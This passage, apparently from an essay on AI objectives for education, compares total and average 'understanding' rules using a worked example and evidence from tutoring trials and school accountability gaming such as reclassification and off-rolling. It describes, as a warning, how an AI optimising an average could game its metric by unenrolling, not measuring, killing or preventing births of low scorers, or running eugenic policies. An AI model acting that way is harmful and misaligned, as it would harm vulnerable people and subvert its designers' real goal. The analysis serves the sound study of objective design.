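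Khalifa and Goldberg's condition may be a good account of how people should talk, but it would be a bad target for an AI. They accept that one can say the astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543, because Copernicus had published, even though most astronomers rejected his theory. An AI that measured its success by this condition would have considered its work on planetary orbits finished that year.

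Other philosophers think a group's understanding or knowledge depends on how the group is organised. In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière (2020) treats understanding as a set of abilities, as Alison Hills does. He imagines a class of randomly chosen people who take turns adding their own answers to a single exam. Even if the class passes, he denies that it understands the subject, because we can't explain its patchwork of answers by treating the class as one thinker. This raises a difficulty for belief merging, which also pieces together beliefs from different people.

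At the other extreme, Delarivière imagines a planet whose inhabitants each play the part of one neuron, so that together they work exactly like the brain and body of an expert. The planet then fills in the exam. He thinks we should say that the planet understands the subject, since it can do everything the expert can. He admits the scenario is wildly implausible, and uses it only to show what group understanding would look like in its clearest form. But an AI that values group understanding would give the planet a perfect score, even though none of its inhabitants needs to understand any of the questions.

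Hiller and Randall (2023) give a more realistic example in *Pluralism About Group Knowledge*, though it concerns knowledge rather than understanding. Several police officers each have a piece of information about a missing child, and together the pieces reveal where the child is. Hiller and Randall say that if nobody puts the pieces together, the police department doesn't know where the child is. But if the department has set up a computer to collate the officers' reports, and the computer prints out the answer and sends it to someone outside the department, they say the department does know, even if none of its officers ever reads the printout.

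Perhaps it does. But if the same were true of understanding, an AI could take the computer's place. It would collect what people report, work out the explanations and store them, and the group would understand more and more while its members learned nothing. An AI that wants people to understand the world would then hardly differ from one that wants to understand it itself.

So designers who care about what people understand have a strong reason to score individuals first, even if Boyd is right that groups can understand things too. The AI would still have a reason to prefer the vaccine laboratory with ten specialists to the one with ten duplicates, because the specialists can probably discover things that the duplicates can't, and each discovery gives the AI something new to teach. It would value the specialists' division of labour as a means, for as long as it helped other people understand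 more.

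## Who gets taught when the population is fixed

Designers who score individuals first still have to combine the scores, and the two most familiar ways are the total and the average. As long as the number of people, n, is fixed, both rules rank plans the same way, though the average may sound fairer. If two plans lead to totals of T₁ and T₂, their averages are T₁/n and T₂/n, and dividing both totals by the same positive number can't change which is larger. The same is true of expected values, so the rules still agree when the AI is unsure what its lessons will achieve. The proof requires n to be the same whatever the AI does, so it would fail if the AI could remove Chi from the count.

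### Each hour goes to whoever gains most

Under the best plan, moving time from one person to another can't add any points. If a plan gave Chi a minute in which Ana would have gained more, moving that minute to Ana would raise the total. As long as nobody's gain per hour rises as the lessons go on, the AI can simply spend each moment on whoever would gain most from it.

In the example the rates are constant, so Ana, who gains 4 points an hour, gets all 10 hours.

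| Who gets the 10 hours | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 40 | 10 | 110 | 36.7 |
| Ana | 100 | 40 | 10 | 150 | 50 |
| Ben | 60 | 60 | 10 | 130 | 43.3 |
| Chi | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| All three equally | 73.3 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 133.3 | 44.4 |

Every hour moved from Ana to Chi lowers the total by 3 points. Chi's starting level of 10 doesn't matter, because the choice depends only on how many points an hour adds. One can defend this as a kind of impartiality, since a point counts the same whoever gains it, which isn't true under rules that send the hours to Ben or Chi. But in a country of a million people, the AI would rank everybody by points per hour and teach from the top of the list until its hours ran out.

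### Do diminishing returns protect slow learners?

An obvious reply is that nobody learns at a constant rate. Ana's first lessons may teach her a lot, but as she runs out of things to learn, the AI will do better to teach somebody else.

To test this, suppose each person's hourly gain shrinks in proportion to the distance left to 100, from the same starting rates as before. Ana has 40 points left to gain and starts at 4 an hour, so she closes her gap at a rate of one tenth per hour. Ben closes his at one thirtieth (2 out of 60) and Chi at one ninetieth (1 out of 90). After h hours of lessons, their gains per hour are

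Ana: 4e^(−h/10)  Ben: 2e^(−h/30)  Chi: e^(−h/90).

The AI teaches Ana until her rate falls to 2, Ben's starting rate, which takes 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 hours. It then has to keep their rates equal. An hour of teaching lowers Ana's rate by about three times the percentage it lowers Ben's, so Ana gets a quarter of the remaining 3.1 hours, about 0.8, and Ben gets three quarters, about 2.3. This brings Ana's total to about 7.7 hours, and Chi gets none. Ana finishes at 81.5, Ben at 44.4 and Chi at 10. Further teaching would at first add about 1.85 points an hour for Ana or Ben, but only 1 for Chi.

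The AI doesn't teach Chi until the rates of both the others have fallen to 1 point an hour. Ana reaches that rate after 10 ln 4 ≈ 13.9 hours of teaching and Ben after 30 ln 2 ≈ 20.8, so Chi gets no time unless the budget exceeds about 35 hours. At that point Ana is at 90, Ben is at 70 and Chi is still at 10. Chi then gets 9 of every 13 further hours, because Chi's rate falls more slowly than the others'.

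So diminishing returns delay Chi's lessons instead of ruling them out, but the result depends heavily on why Chi is behind. Suppose all three closed their gaps as fast as Ana. Chi would then gain 9 points an hour at first, Ben 6 and Ana 4. With 10 hours, the AI would spend about 7 on Chi, 3 on Ben and none on Ana. Diminishing returns therefore give good protection to people who understand little for lack of teaching, but much less to those who understand little because they learn slowly.

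A bigger budget might help Chi more. An AI can run many lessons at once, some of them very cheaply. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI tutors on students answering questions in the style of the GRE, an entry exam for postgraduate courses. Running the AI for a one-hour session cost about $0.07 with the cheapest tutor and $21.24 with the most expensive, and they detected no difference in learning gains among the tutors. With a fixed amount of money, an AI following the total rule would rather give more than 300 people the cheapest tutor than one person the most expensive. If teaching were that cheap for everybody, Chi would probably get lessons too. But the AI would still compare each of Chi's lessons with the best other use of the same computing power, and some people need things that remain scarce, such as a human teacher sitting next to them.

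### Slow learners or bad lessons

Chi's rate of 1 point an hour might also depend on the lessons. Somebody who can't yet add fractions will learn almost nothing from an hour of algebra, however well the teacher explains it. If a different kind of lesson would bring Chi above 4 points an hour, the AI would switch to teaching Chi and the total would rise, so it has a good reason to look for one.

Some evidence suggests that the kind of help matters a lot to people who are stuck. LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, ran a randomised trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When pupils got a maths question wrong, the platform gave some of them a pre-written hint and others a live chat with a tutor. Of those who got a hint, 65 percent answered correctly on their second try, compared with 91 percent of those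 who chatted with a human tutor. The gap was smaller on the first question of the next topic, where pupils given hints got 56 percent right, those with human tutors 61 percent, and those with an AI tutor whose messages a human checked 66 percent. The trial was too small to be sure that the AI tutor beat the human tutors.

Economists have studied how schools spread skills among pupils, as well as how much skill they produce, since at least Brown and Saks (1975), in *The production and distribution of cognitive skills within schools*. A teacher with a mixed class has much the same problem as the AI. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2011), in *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, wrote this problem down as a model in which a pupil's final score is

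y = x + f(x̄) + g(e) · h(x* − x) + chance.

Here x is the pupil's starting score, x̄ is the average starting score of the classmates, e is the teacher's effort and x* is the level at which the teacher pitches the lesson. The function h shrinks as the lesson gets further from the pupil's level in either direction, and is zero beyond a certain distance, where the pupil learns nothing from the teacher.

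The teacher chooses x* and e to maximize the reward minus the burden of the effort. If the reward rises linearly with pupils' scores, which amounts to the total rule, the best level is the class median (assuming starting scores are symmetric around a single peak), because that puts the most pupils within reach. The best level is above the median if gains at the top earn the teacher more, and below it if gains at the bottom do. A class teacher who follows the total rule, and so teaches to the median, may fail to reach Ana as well as Chi. A tutor who teaches one person at a time can pitch every lesson correctly, and would then add the same amount to anybody's score, because pupils in the model can differ in where they start but not in how fast they learn. Chi is neglected in the example only because Chi also learns more slowly.

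Duflo and colleagues tested the model in western Kenya in 2005, in 121 primary schools that had a single first-grade class and received money for a second teacher. In 60 of these schools, chosen at random, they split the class into a top half and a bottom half by earlier exam scores, which is called tracking. The other 61 schools split theirs at random. After 18 months, pupils in the tracking schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, or 0.18 after adjusting for differences such as starting scores. The advantage was still about as large a year after the experiment ended, when most of the pupils were back in mixed classes.

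Tracking helped both the top half and the bottom half, though one might have expected it to hurt the bottom half. The results differed by type of teacher. Civil-service teachers have secure jobs, while the newly hired teachers had one-year contracts and had to earn a renewal.

| Gain from tracking, in standard deviations | Bottom half | Top half |
|---|---|---|
| All teachers | 0.156 | 0.192 |
| Civil-service teachers | 0.048 | 0.225 |
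| Contract teachers | 0.255 | 0.164 |

Effort probably explains part of this pattern. In schools that split classes at random, unannounced visitors found civil-service teachers in class and teaching only 45 percent of the time. Those given the top half of a tracked class were teaching 11 percentage points more often, while those given the bottom half taught about as often as teachers in the randomly split schools. Contract teachers taught roughly three quarters of the time with either half. Duflo and colleagues think Kenyan teachers have more to gain from strong pupils, because schools are judged on an exam at the end of eighth grade and many weaker pupils drop out before they can take it. They inferred this from scores and attendance, and did not observe the level of the lessons. The differences between the two halves within each row could also be due to chance.

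Still, pupils in the bottom half of these classes gained a quarter of a standard deviation when they had a contract teacher and lessons nearer their level. This supports the reply, since a poor record under bad teaching is weak evidence about what good teaching would achieve. But it doesn't show that the AI would choose Chi over Ana. Tracking took no teachers away from the top half, so the experiment didn't test a trade-off between the two groups, and better-pitched lessons raised both by similar amounts. If good teaching doubled both Chi's rate and Ana's, the AI would still teach only Ana.

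Human help may be worth most to weaker students, too. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) compares AI tutoring alone with AI tutoring backed by remote human tutors, and reports the largest improvement among the lower-performing students whom the human tutors helped proactively. But the AI would also have to weigh the tutors' hours.

Some people also learn slowly at first and faster later. According to *Who Benefits, and When?* (2026), lower-performing students who used an AI system for mathematics improved later and more slowly than the others, and often needed time to build foundations before harder problems helped them. Always teaching whoever gains most right now can then fail even by the standard of the total rule. Suppose Chi gains 1 point an hour for 5 hours and then, with the basics in place, 8 points an hour. Ten hours with Chi would add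 45 points, more than the 40 from teaching Ana. An AI would choose Chi only if it compared whole plans rather than each person's gain in the next hour.

### When taught people teach others

Another reply is that Chi will learn from Ana. Suppose that whenever anyone gains a point, each of the other two picks up a fraction s of a point. An hour with Ana then adds 4(1 + 2s) points to the total, an hour with Ben 2(1 + 2s) and an hour with Chi 1 + 2s. The order is the same, but the difference between teaching Ana and teaching Chi has grown from 3 points to 3(1 + 2s), so the spillovers give the AI an even stronger reason to teach Ana.

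Teaching Ana could still leave Chi better off than teaching Chi directly. If Chi picks up a share s of Ana's 40-point gain, Chi gains 40s points, which is more than the 10 points from direct teaching when s is above a quarter. For the lessons to go to Chi instead, Chi would have to be much better than Ana at passing things on. Even if Ana passed on nothing, Chi would need to pass on more than 3 points for every point gained. This is possible if, say, Chi teaches a class of 40 children, but the main reason to teach Chi would then be to benefit the children.

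The Kenyan experiment gives a rough idea of how large spillovers are. In the schools that split classes at random, some pupils happened to get stronger classmates than others. Duflo and colleagues estimate that raising classmates' average final score by one standard deviation raises a pupil's own score by 0.445 standard deviations. Classes had about 44 pupils, so if one pupil gains a point, the other 43 each have a classmate average about 1/43 of a point higher, and each gains about 0.01 points. Together they gain nearly half a point, which would matter to an AI following the total rule. But if Ana gained 40 points, Chi would gain only about 0.4, or 0.8 on the larger estimate for pupils who started in the bottom quarter.

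This calculation stretches the evidence, because the estimate comes from small chance differences in who shared a classroom and includes any changes teachers made in response. Pupils in the middle half showed no gain from stronger classmates, perhaps because the lessons became too advanced for them. In the tracking schools, pupils near the median ended up with similar scores whichever half they joined, although the average starting scores of their classmates in the two halves differed by 1.6 standard deviations.

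Deliberate teaching would presumably pass on more than sharing a classroom does. Once the AI had used up its own hours, it would have reason to encourage Ana to tutor Chi in her spare time, since that would add points. So on this reply Chi gets some help, but only as much as Ana is willing and able to give.

### Gains from AI tutors by prior attainment

Several recent trials split their results by what people knew at the start, which helps test whether people like Chi really gain less from an hour with an AI tutor.

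The trial by Northcutt and colleagues comes closest to measuring gain per hour. They randomly assigned students to an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and analyzed results from 2,383 people. In the mathematics part, AI tutoring raised scores by 6.9 percentage points more than the videos did. The gains were clear in the two lowest of four groups, whose students had initially answered 13 or fewer of the 27 questions correctly. The result for the highest group, with 18 or more correct, was inconclusive. Those students may still have gained something, but they had less room to improve.

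Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, found a sharper contrast among 770 students at ten Taipei high schools who took a five-month Python course. All had the same AI chatbot. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm picked each practice problem to suit the student, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. On a final exam taken without AI, the algorithm raised beginners' scores by 0.215 standard deviations and those of students with some experience by only 0.008. It also seemed to help more at less selective schools (0.173 standard deviations, against 0.039 at more selective ones).

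This is encouraging for people who start behind, but the trial tested the choice of problems, not the chatbot. The students had also rated their own experience. More importantly for an AI with limited hours, Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the overall gain to students spending more time on the platform and making more attempts. Beginners may have gained more because they worked longer, rather than because they learned more per hour.

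*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), however, reports a randomised experiment with 318 university students in which those with stronger prior knowledge, or from higher-ranked universities, tended to benefit more from AI help. These students were more likely to question the AI and take the lead in using it, and the link between background and exam score was much weaker after accounting for this behaviour. Perhaps weaker students could learn to use the AI in the same way, but advising them to do so may not always work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which novices who received only prompts to reflect on their work often failed to act on them.

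Other results are harder to use. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, found that an AI tutor raised science scores in English secondary schools by a third of a standard deviation, with no clear difference for pupils eligible for free school meals. But eligibility reflects family income, and many poor pupils learn quickly. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), which pools US studies of tutoring software, reports an average effect of 0.234 standard deviations in studies aimed at students with low prior knowledge and 0.275 in the rest. Only the second figure is statistically significant, and the two are too close to show that either group gained more.

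Reports of a narrowing gap need particular care. In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026), the gap between students with high and low prior knowledge shrank by 56 percent in the control condition, even though the weaker students barely improved. The gap must have narrowed mainly because the stronger students' scores fell on the final test, which was much harder than the first. An AI following the total rule would count that as a loss.

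The trials don't show whether slow learners gain less. The two largest that split results by prior knowledge suggest that people who start lower gain more, which is some evidence against the pattern in the example. But knowing little at the start is different from learning slowly. A beginner at Python may pick it up faster than anybody else in the class, and a university student who gets 9 of 27 GRE questions right is probably well above the average adult in mathematics. To find out how Chi would fare, researchers would have to measure how fast people learn from good lessons, then compare what an extra hour adds for fast and slow learners. Even if slow learners gained more on average, the AI would still go by each person's own rate, and somebody who gained less than the others from every kind of lesson would still have the lowest priority.

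## Average understanding when people can be removed or never born

The total and average rules agreed about Ana, Ben and Chi only because the AI couldn't change how many people there were. When it can change that, it can raise the average by removing Chi. The three start at 60, 40 and 10, which averages 36.7. Without Chi, the average is 50. If the AI kept all three, the highest average it could reach would also be 50, by spending all 10 of its hours teaching Ana. Removing Chi takes no teaching, so the AI would still have those 10 hours left.

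| Who counts | Average with no teaching | Average after 10 hours with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chi | 36.7 | 50 |
| Ana and Ben | 50 | 70 |
| Ana | 60 | 100 |

If the AI kept only Ana and taught her everything, average understanding would be 100, the highest the scale allows. A world of eight billion people who all understood everything would have the same average.

When n people average A, removing someone who scores u raises the average by (A − u)/(n − 1), so it helps whenever that person is below the average. In a country of a million people, removing someone 40 points below the average raises it by only 0.00004 points, but teaching that raises one person's score by 40 points has the same effect. A large population therefore doesn't make the AI favor teaching over removal, because it shrinks both effects equally. The AI would choose whichever took fewer resources.

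The incentive to remove people would not end with those who start below the average. Removing them raises the average, so people who used to be above it fall below. Only those tied for the top score are safe. If everybody had the same score, the AI would gain nothing by removing anyone, so an AI that could easily teach everyone to the same high level would be much less dangerous. But some people will always be below the average, if only because they have just been born.

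### Newborns, dementia and immigration

A newborn understands almost nothing, so every birth lowers the average at first. If Ana has a baby who scores 0, the average falls from 36.7 to 27.5, although nobody has forgotten anything.

The child may make up for this later. But suppose everyone lives to 80, and each person's understanding climbs steadily from 0 to 60 over the first 20 years and then stays at 60. With equal numbers of people at every age, the average is 52.5. If births stop, the average rises as the last children grow up, reaches 60 after 20 years, and stays there for another 60 years until the last people die. The average is then undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero, so the designers would have had to decide in advance how the AI should rank an empty world. An AI that expected to be penalised for emptiness would allow some births, but it would still prefer a shrinking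 population to a stable one, because a shrinking population has proportionally fewer children.

Scoring whole lives instead of moments would remove the penalty for being young. This would only partly solve the problem, because the AI would still have a reason to prevent the births of people it expected to end up below the average.

Dementia raises the same problem at the other end of life. Someone's score might fall from 70 to 5, which would give the AI a strong reason to look for a treatment. But until it finds one, no lesson will bring that person back above the average, and removing the person would raise the average immediately. Under the total rule, removing someone who scores 5 would lower the total by 5 points.

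Immigration itself changes the average only if the counted population has a border. Suppose a woman who scores 40 moves from a country that averages 30 to one that averages 50. Both averages fall, because she was above the first country's average and is below the second's. An AI serving either country would have a reason to stop her, even if she would learn far more after the move. If the AI counted the whole world, her move would not change the average, and anything she learned afterwards would raise it.

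### Killing, preventing births, reclassifying and not measuring

The average without Chi is 50 whether Chi dies, was never born, falls outside the definition of who counts, or misses the test. These are very different things to do to a person, and they need different safeguards.

Killing people is the worst way to raise average understanding and the easiest to forbid. But a ban on killing doesn't cover letting people die, so an AI that advised hospitals on whom to treat first could still put Chi at the bottom of every list.

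Preventing births is harder to forbid, because there is no identifiable victim and almost any social policy affects how many children people have. Cheaper contraception, more expensive housing and longer education might all lead people to have fewer children or have them later. Some of these policies can be justified on other grounds, so an outsider who saw the AI recommend one would find it hard to tell whether those grounds were its reason.

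Reclassifying someone keeps them alive but removes them from the counted population. If that population is everyone enrolled with the AI, the AI could end Chi's enrolment. Nothing Chi learned afterwards would affect the average, so the AI would have no reason to teach Chi.

If the AI stops measuring Chi, the record changes but nobody's understanding does. This helps an AI whose goal is a high recorded average, but not one whose goal is for people to understand. Reclassification helps only if the goal refers to a label the AI can change.

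So better tests and a firmer definition of who counts would stop the two milder methods, but not killing or preventing births. Stopping only the milder methods could even make things worse for Chi, because an AI that has already excluded Chi on paper gains nothing further from Chi's death.

### Replacing slow learners

The total rule seems to protect Chi, because removing Chi lowers the total from 110 to 100. But this protection can disappear when someone else could take Chi's place. Suppose Chi were replaced by Dev, a newcomer who understands nothing yet but gains 6 points an hour. The AI would spend its 10 hours on Dev, and the final scores would be 60, 40 and 60. The total would be 160 and the average 53.3, compared with a total of 150 and an average of 50 at best with Chi.

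If there were room for both Chi and Dev, the total rule would favour keeping both, for a total of 170. It supports the swap only when something such as food or housing limits the number of people. The average rule favours the swap even when there is plenty of room, because keeping all four people would lower the average to 42.5.

Births and deaths eventually replace everyone, so an AI could raise both total and average understanding without killing anyone, by influencing who has children. If it believed that quick learners tend to have children who also learn quickly, it would encourage them to have more children and discourage everyone else. This would be a eugenics programme, and neither rule gives the AI a reason not to run it.

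### Whether the average is a good measure at all

Three objections suggest that the average is the wrong measure of how well people understand the world, and that requiring the AI to raise it only by decent means would therefore not be enough.

The average rule ranks two people who both score 90 above a population of 1,001 in which a thousand score 90 and one scores 89, because the averages are 90 and 89.999. Most people who care about understanding would surely prefer the larger group. If scores can be negative, for instance because somebody's beliefs are mostly false, the AI would also prefer a thousand deluded people at −50 plus one at −49 to just two at −50, because the larger group's average is slightly higher.

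A defender of the average might answer that we want people to understand things, but don't want extra people to exist in order to understand them. That view is reasonable, but someone who holds it should be roughly indifferent between the pair and the larger group. It is hard to see why one person's missing point should make the pair better.

A second objection appeals to the mere addition principle from population ethics, which says that adding someone with a positive score, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make a population worse. If Dee, who scores 30, joins Ana, Ben and Chi, the average falls from 36.7 to 35. Dee understands a fair amount and the other three lose nothing, yet the average rule counts her arrival as a loss. Whether her arrival counts as a loss depends entirely on how much other people understand. If the counted population included the dead, the AI might have to find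 out how much the ancient Egyptians understood before it could tell whether Dee's birth was an improvement.

English schools run into this problem when they admit pupils. One of their official ratings, Progress 8, compares pupils' exam results at 16 with those of others who did equally well at the end of primary school, then averages the differences across the school. Tes' *Taking on pupils in need of a school place ‘damages’ Progress 8* quotes researchers who found that one school had "severely damaged" its score by giving places to pupils who needed them. A school that anticipates this may turn such pupils away, which keeps them out of its average much as preventing a birth would. The University of Bristol's *League tables ‘punish and reward wrong schools’, new analysis shows* raises the worry that schools may do this to pupils with special educational needs.

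The third objection is about merging groups. Suppose a school district has two schools, and within each school everyone has the same score.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| West School | 100 pupils, average 99 | 85 pupils, average 100 |
| East School | 100 pupils, average 49 | 100 pupils, average 50 |
| Whole district | 200 pupils, average 74 | 185 pupils, average 73 |

Both schools have improved by a point, but the district has got worse by a point. This violates No Simpson, the principle that if group X does better than group Y, and group Z does better than group W, then X and Z together do better than Y and W together. The name refers to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. The total rule can't violate the principle, because if X's total is larger than Y's and Z's is larger than W's, then X and Z together have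 a larger total than Y and W together. By the total rule, West got worse, since its total fell from 9,900 to 8,500.

No Simpson may simply be a mistake that people make about averages. The baseball player David Justice had a better batting average than Derek Jeter in both 1995 (.253 to .250) and 1996 (.321 to .314). But Jeter's average over the two seasons together was better, .310 to .270, because most of his turns at bat came in 1996, when both men hit well, and most of Justice's came in 1995. People find this surprising, and perhaps they should just learn to expect it.

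The defence of No Simpson is that a player who really was the better hitter in each season must have been the better hitter over both. On this view, the example discredits the batting average as a measure of how good a hitter is. The same would go for average understanding as a measure of how well a group is doing.

A more careful critic will point out that the principle feels obvious because we imagine groups that keep the same number of members, and that the average never violates it in those cases. Defenders of the principle reply that group size makes no difference to the underlying idea. Once we know every pupil's score before and after, and which pupils came and went, it shouldn't matter where we draw the line between the two schools.

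But that is consistent with the average rule, since the district's average falls from 74 to 73 wherever we draw the line. Under the rule, knowing that each part improved isn't enough to tell whether the whole district did. West improved, but it also shrank from 50 to 46 percent of the district, and the size of each part matters when we combine them. Anyone who insists that size can't matter seems already to assume that a group's value adds up, as it does under the total rule. So No Simpson will probably not persuade someone who finds averages attractive, and mere addition is the stronger objection.

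### Several tutors with a group each

*No Simpson* is more useful as a warning about dividing the work. If each school had its own AI tutor, rewarded for that school's average, both would report success while the district got worse. West's tutor would also have had no reason to keep the 15 pupils who left, because they all scored 99, the same as everyone else at the school, and losing them didn't change its average.

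Moving a pupil from one tutor to another can even raise both tutors' averages. Suppose one tutor teaches Ana, who scores 60, and Ben, who scores 40, while another teaches only Chi, who scores 10. If Ben moves to Chi's group, the first group's average rises from 50 to 60 and the second's from 10 to 25. Nobody has learned anything, and the average of all three is still 36.7. Both averages rise whenever the person who moves scores below the average of the group they leave and above the average of the group they join. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's supposed joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

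The move could even do harm without either tutor's results showing it. If the disruption made each of the three people forget 5 points' worth of what they knew, the groups would average 55 and 20, both higher than before, but the overall average would fall to 31.7.

In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) predicted that American schools would try something similar. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law that year, required pupils with disabilities to meet a proficiency target as a separate group. Figlio and Getzler expected schools to help that group reach its target by classifying fairly high-achieving pupils with mild dyslexia as disabled, to serve as "ringers".

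When schools move their weakest pupils, the receiving school's average usually falls. *Academies move difficult pupils to other schools to boost their results* (Tes, 2015) reported research suggesting that some English secondary schools arranged for their most challenging pupils to transfer to neighbouring schools before their exams. Those pupils would probably have been below average there too. Rewarding every tutor for the whole population's average would remove the incentive to pass people around, but the tutors would still gain if Chi left the population altogether.

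### What American schools did

The closest thing to a real trial of the average rule is the rating of schools by average scores or pass rates, which many governments have done. A pass rate is also an average, with each pupil counting as 1 or 0, and a school can raise it by excluding pupils who are likely to fail.

Florida introduced a new statewide test in the 1996–97 school year and used it to identify weak schools. Pupils in most disability categories didn't count towards their school's result. Figlio and Getzler examined more than 4 million yearly records of pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties between 1991 and 1999. They compared each pupil with the same pupil in other years, so lasting differences between pupils could not explain the results.

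In Figlio and Getzler's simplest comparison, a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category rose by 5.6 percentage points once the test began. That is a very large increase, since only 8.9 percent of the sample were in those categories. The test probably didn't cause all of it, because the share of pupils in exempt categories had already grown from 7.3 percent to 8.8 percent in the years before. After allowing for a steady trend, they put the rise at 1 percentage point for better-off pupils and 3.9 points more for pupils eligible for free school lunches, who tend to score lower. In the two counties where they had earlier test scores, and with a separate trend for each income group, the extra rise for poorer pupils was only 1.6 points. The size of the estimate depends a good deal on the method, but the extra rise for poorer pupils persists throughout.

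The timing is stronger evidence that schools reclassified pupils because of the ratings. Fourth grade was the first year in which a pupil's score affected the school's rating. Among poorer pupils not already classified as disabled, the share who entered an exempt category between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3 percent before the test to 3.8 percent afterwards. Among better-off pupils it stayed at 1.9 percent, and neither group's share changed significantly in the other elementary grades. Schools with many poor pupils, which were most at risk of a low rating, also reclassified more pupils than other schools.

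Figlio and Getzler describe two other working papers from 2002 that reached similar conclusions by different methods. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback used the cut-offs in Texas's rating system, where a small improvement could earn a school a better reward, and found that schools responded by changing which pupils were tested. In Chicago, Brian Jacob found that low achievers in struggling schools were the most likely to enter special education. He controlled for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds, but did not compare each pupil with the same pupil in other years.

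Chicago's policy, which began in 1996, also excluded special-education pupils' scores. How much a school could avoid sanctions by placing more pupils in special education depended on its earlier results. In *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement*, Cohen (2007) used this difference between schools as a natural experiment to study how special education affects pupils' attendance, grades and chances of finishing high school.

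Texas schools seem to have used several methods at once. Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, report that low achievers in elementary schools were disproportionately likely to be left out of the state test, through special-education exemptions, language exemptions or missing scores. The schools' gains on that test did not appear on a second test that carried no penalties. In high schools, sharp increases in ninth-graders repeating the year or disappearing were correlated with higher tenth-grade scores. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, and some of those pupils would have left anyway. But Deming (2016) also lists encouraging pupils to drop out among the ways schools can respond to such ratings, and Figlio and Getzler quote a Virginia superintendent who said openly that it was "to the school's advantage to drop slow learners".

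### Off-rolling in England

In England, the equivalent practice is off-rolling, in which a school informally removes pupils from its register, often to improve its exam results. Because it is informal, nobody records it directly. The Education Policy Institute's *Unexplained pupil exits* followed three year groups through secondary school and counted pupils who left a school without an official exclusion or a family reason such as a change of address. The share was 7.8 percent in the group due to finish in 2011, 7.2 percent in the 2014 group and 8.1 percent, or 49,100 pupils, in the 2017 group, so it did not rise steadily.

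About one in eight pupils with low attainment at primary school left in this way, compared with one in twelve of all pupils. Among pupils in contact with social services, one in three did. Six percent of schools accounted for 23 percent of these exits.

These numbers are consistent with off-rolling but don't prove it, since pupils with difficult lives also change schools for other reasons. Hazell, in *One in 12 secondary pupils?*, warned against reading all the exits as off-rolling. The institute counted more than 60,000 pupils in a second report but cautioned, as Tes noted, that the data couldn't show whether a move was in the pupil's interest. However, Tes also reported on a document that provides some direct evidence of motive. In it, a trust that runs several schools considered whether it could improve its league-table scores by taking low achievers off the register.

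To see how much schools gain when pupils leave, researchers have recalculated the tables, counting each pupil at every school they attended in proportion to the time spent there. FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left 2018, part two* (2018) gives a small average effect for groups of schools run by the same trust, a change of −0.04 in Progress 8, where one point is about one exam grade in each subject. Some trusts' scores fell much further. According to Schools Week's *Major MAT progress 8 scores tumble when accounting for ex-pupils*, the Harris Federation's score fell from 0.54 to 0.39 and Outwood Grange's from 0.48 to 0.36.

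The differences are larger still for individual schools. FFT Education Datalab found that some schools' recalculated pass rates would be up to 17 percentage points lower. It concluded that some schools were "managing out" pupils before January of their final year, when the list of pupils who count in the tables is broadly fixed. A lower recalculated rate doesn't by itself show that a school pushed anybody out, but it shows how much a school's pass rate can benefit when certain pupils leave.

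### From school staff to an AI

The evidence from schools shows that some people act on this incentive even though they chose to work with children and must answer to parents and inspectors, but that most don't act on it much. The unexplained exits in England were concentrated in a small minority of schools, and the best-supported effects in Florida amount to a few percentage points or less. Presumably most teachers thought that getting rid of pupils was wrong, or feared being caught. An AI with strong values besides the average might behave like the typical school. If the average were its only goal, only the risk of being stopped would restrain it.

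Schools also faced outside pressure. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues explain that a Texas school with the lowest rating could face layoffs or closure. Staff who excluded a pupil were mostly protecting their jobs, and had no reason to go further than the rating required. An AI whose terminal goal was a high average would always have reason to raise it further.

Much of the American evidence concerns reclassification and missing scores, which help a school because officials judge it by recorded results. It therefore applies most directly to an AI whose designers reward it for test scores. Schools also have duties to pupils who don't count towards their ratings, whereas an AI that cared only about the average would have no reason to help Chi once Chi stopped counting. A Florida child in an exempt category still had a teacher, and American schools at the time spent on average 1.9 times as much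 on a pupil in special education as on other pupils. Figlio and Getzler argue that some children would have been better off in ordinary classes, but others may well have benefited.

For an AI that values actual understanding, pupils in England who left their school's register are a closer parallel, but they could go to another school. An AI that counted everyone in the world would have nowhere else to send people. We can't learn from studies of schools how likely such an AI would be to kill people or prevent births. The reason to worry is that removing people with below-average understanding, or preventing their births, would raise the average.

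Deming's more general point is that incentives push schools towards the cheapest way of raising scores. This probably applies even more strongly to an optimiser, which would compare costs deliberately. At first, the comparison might favour teaching. Teaching Ana for 10 hours raises the average as much as removing Chi does, and it would cost about 70 cents with the cheapest AI tutor that Northcutt and colleagues tested. Removing a person would probably cost more. The danger of removal would grow later, once everyone who learned easily had been taught and the people still below the average were those whom lessons help least.

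## Total understanding and the incentive to create more people

The total rule counts Dee's arrival as a gain of 30 points, whereas the average rule counted it as a loss. The total rule would also favour adding people who understand far less than she does. Teaching Ana for ten hours adds 40 points to the total, but so would adding forty people who each score 1, even if nobody taught Ana, Ben or Chi anything.

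| | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching, no newcomers | 3 | 110 | 36.7 |
| Ten hours with Ana | 3 | 150 | 50 |
| Forty newcomers who score 1 | 43 | 150 | 3.5 |

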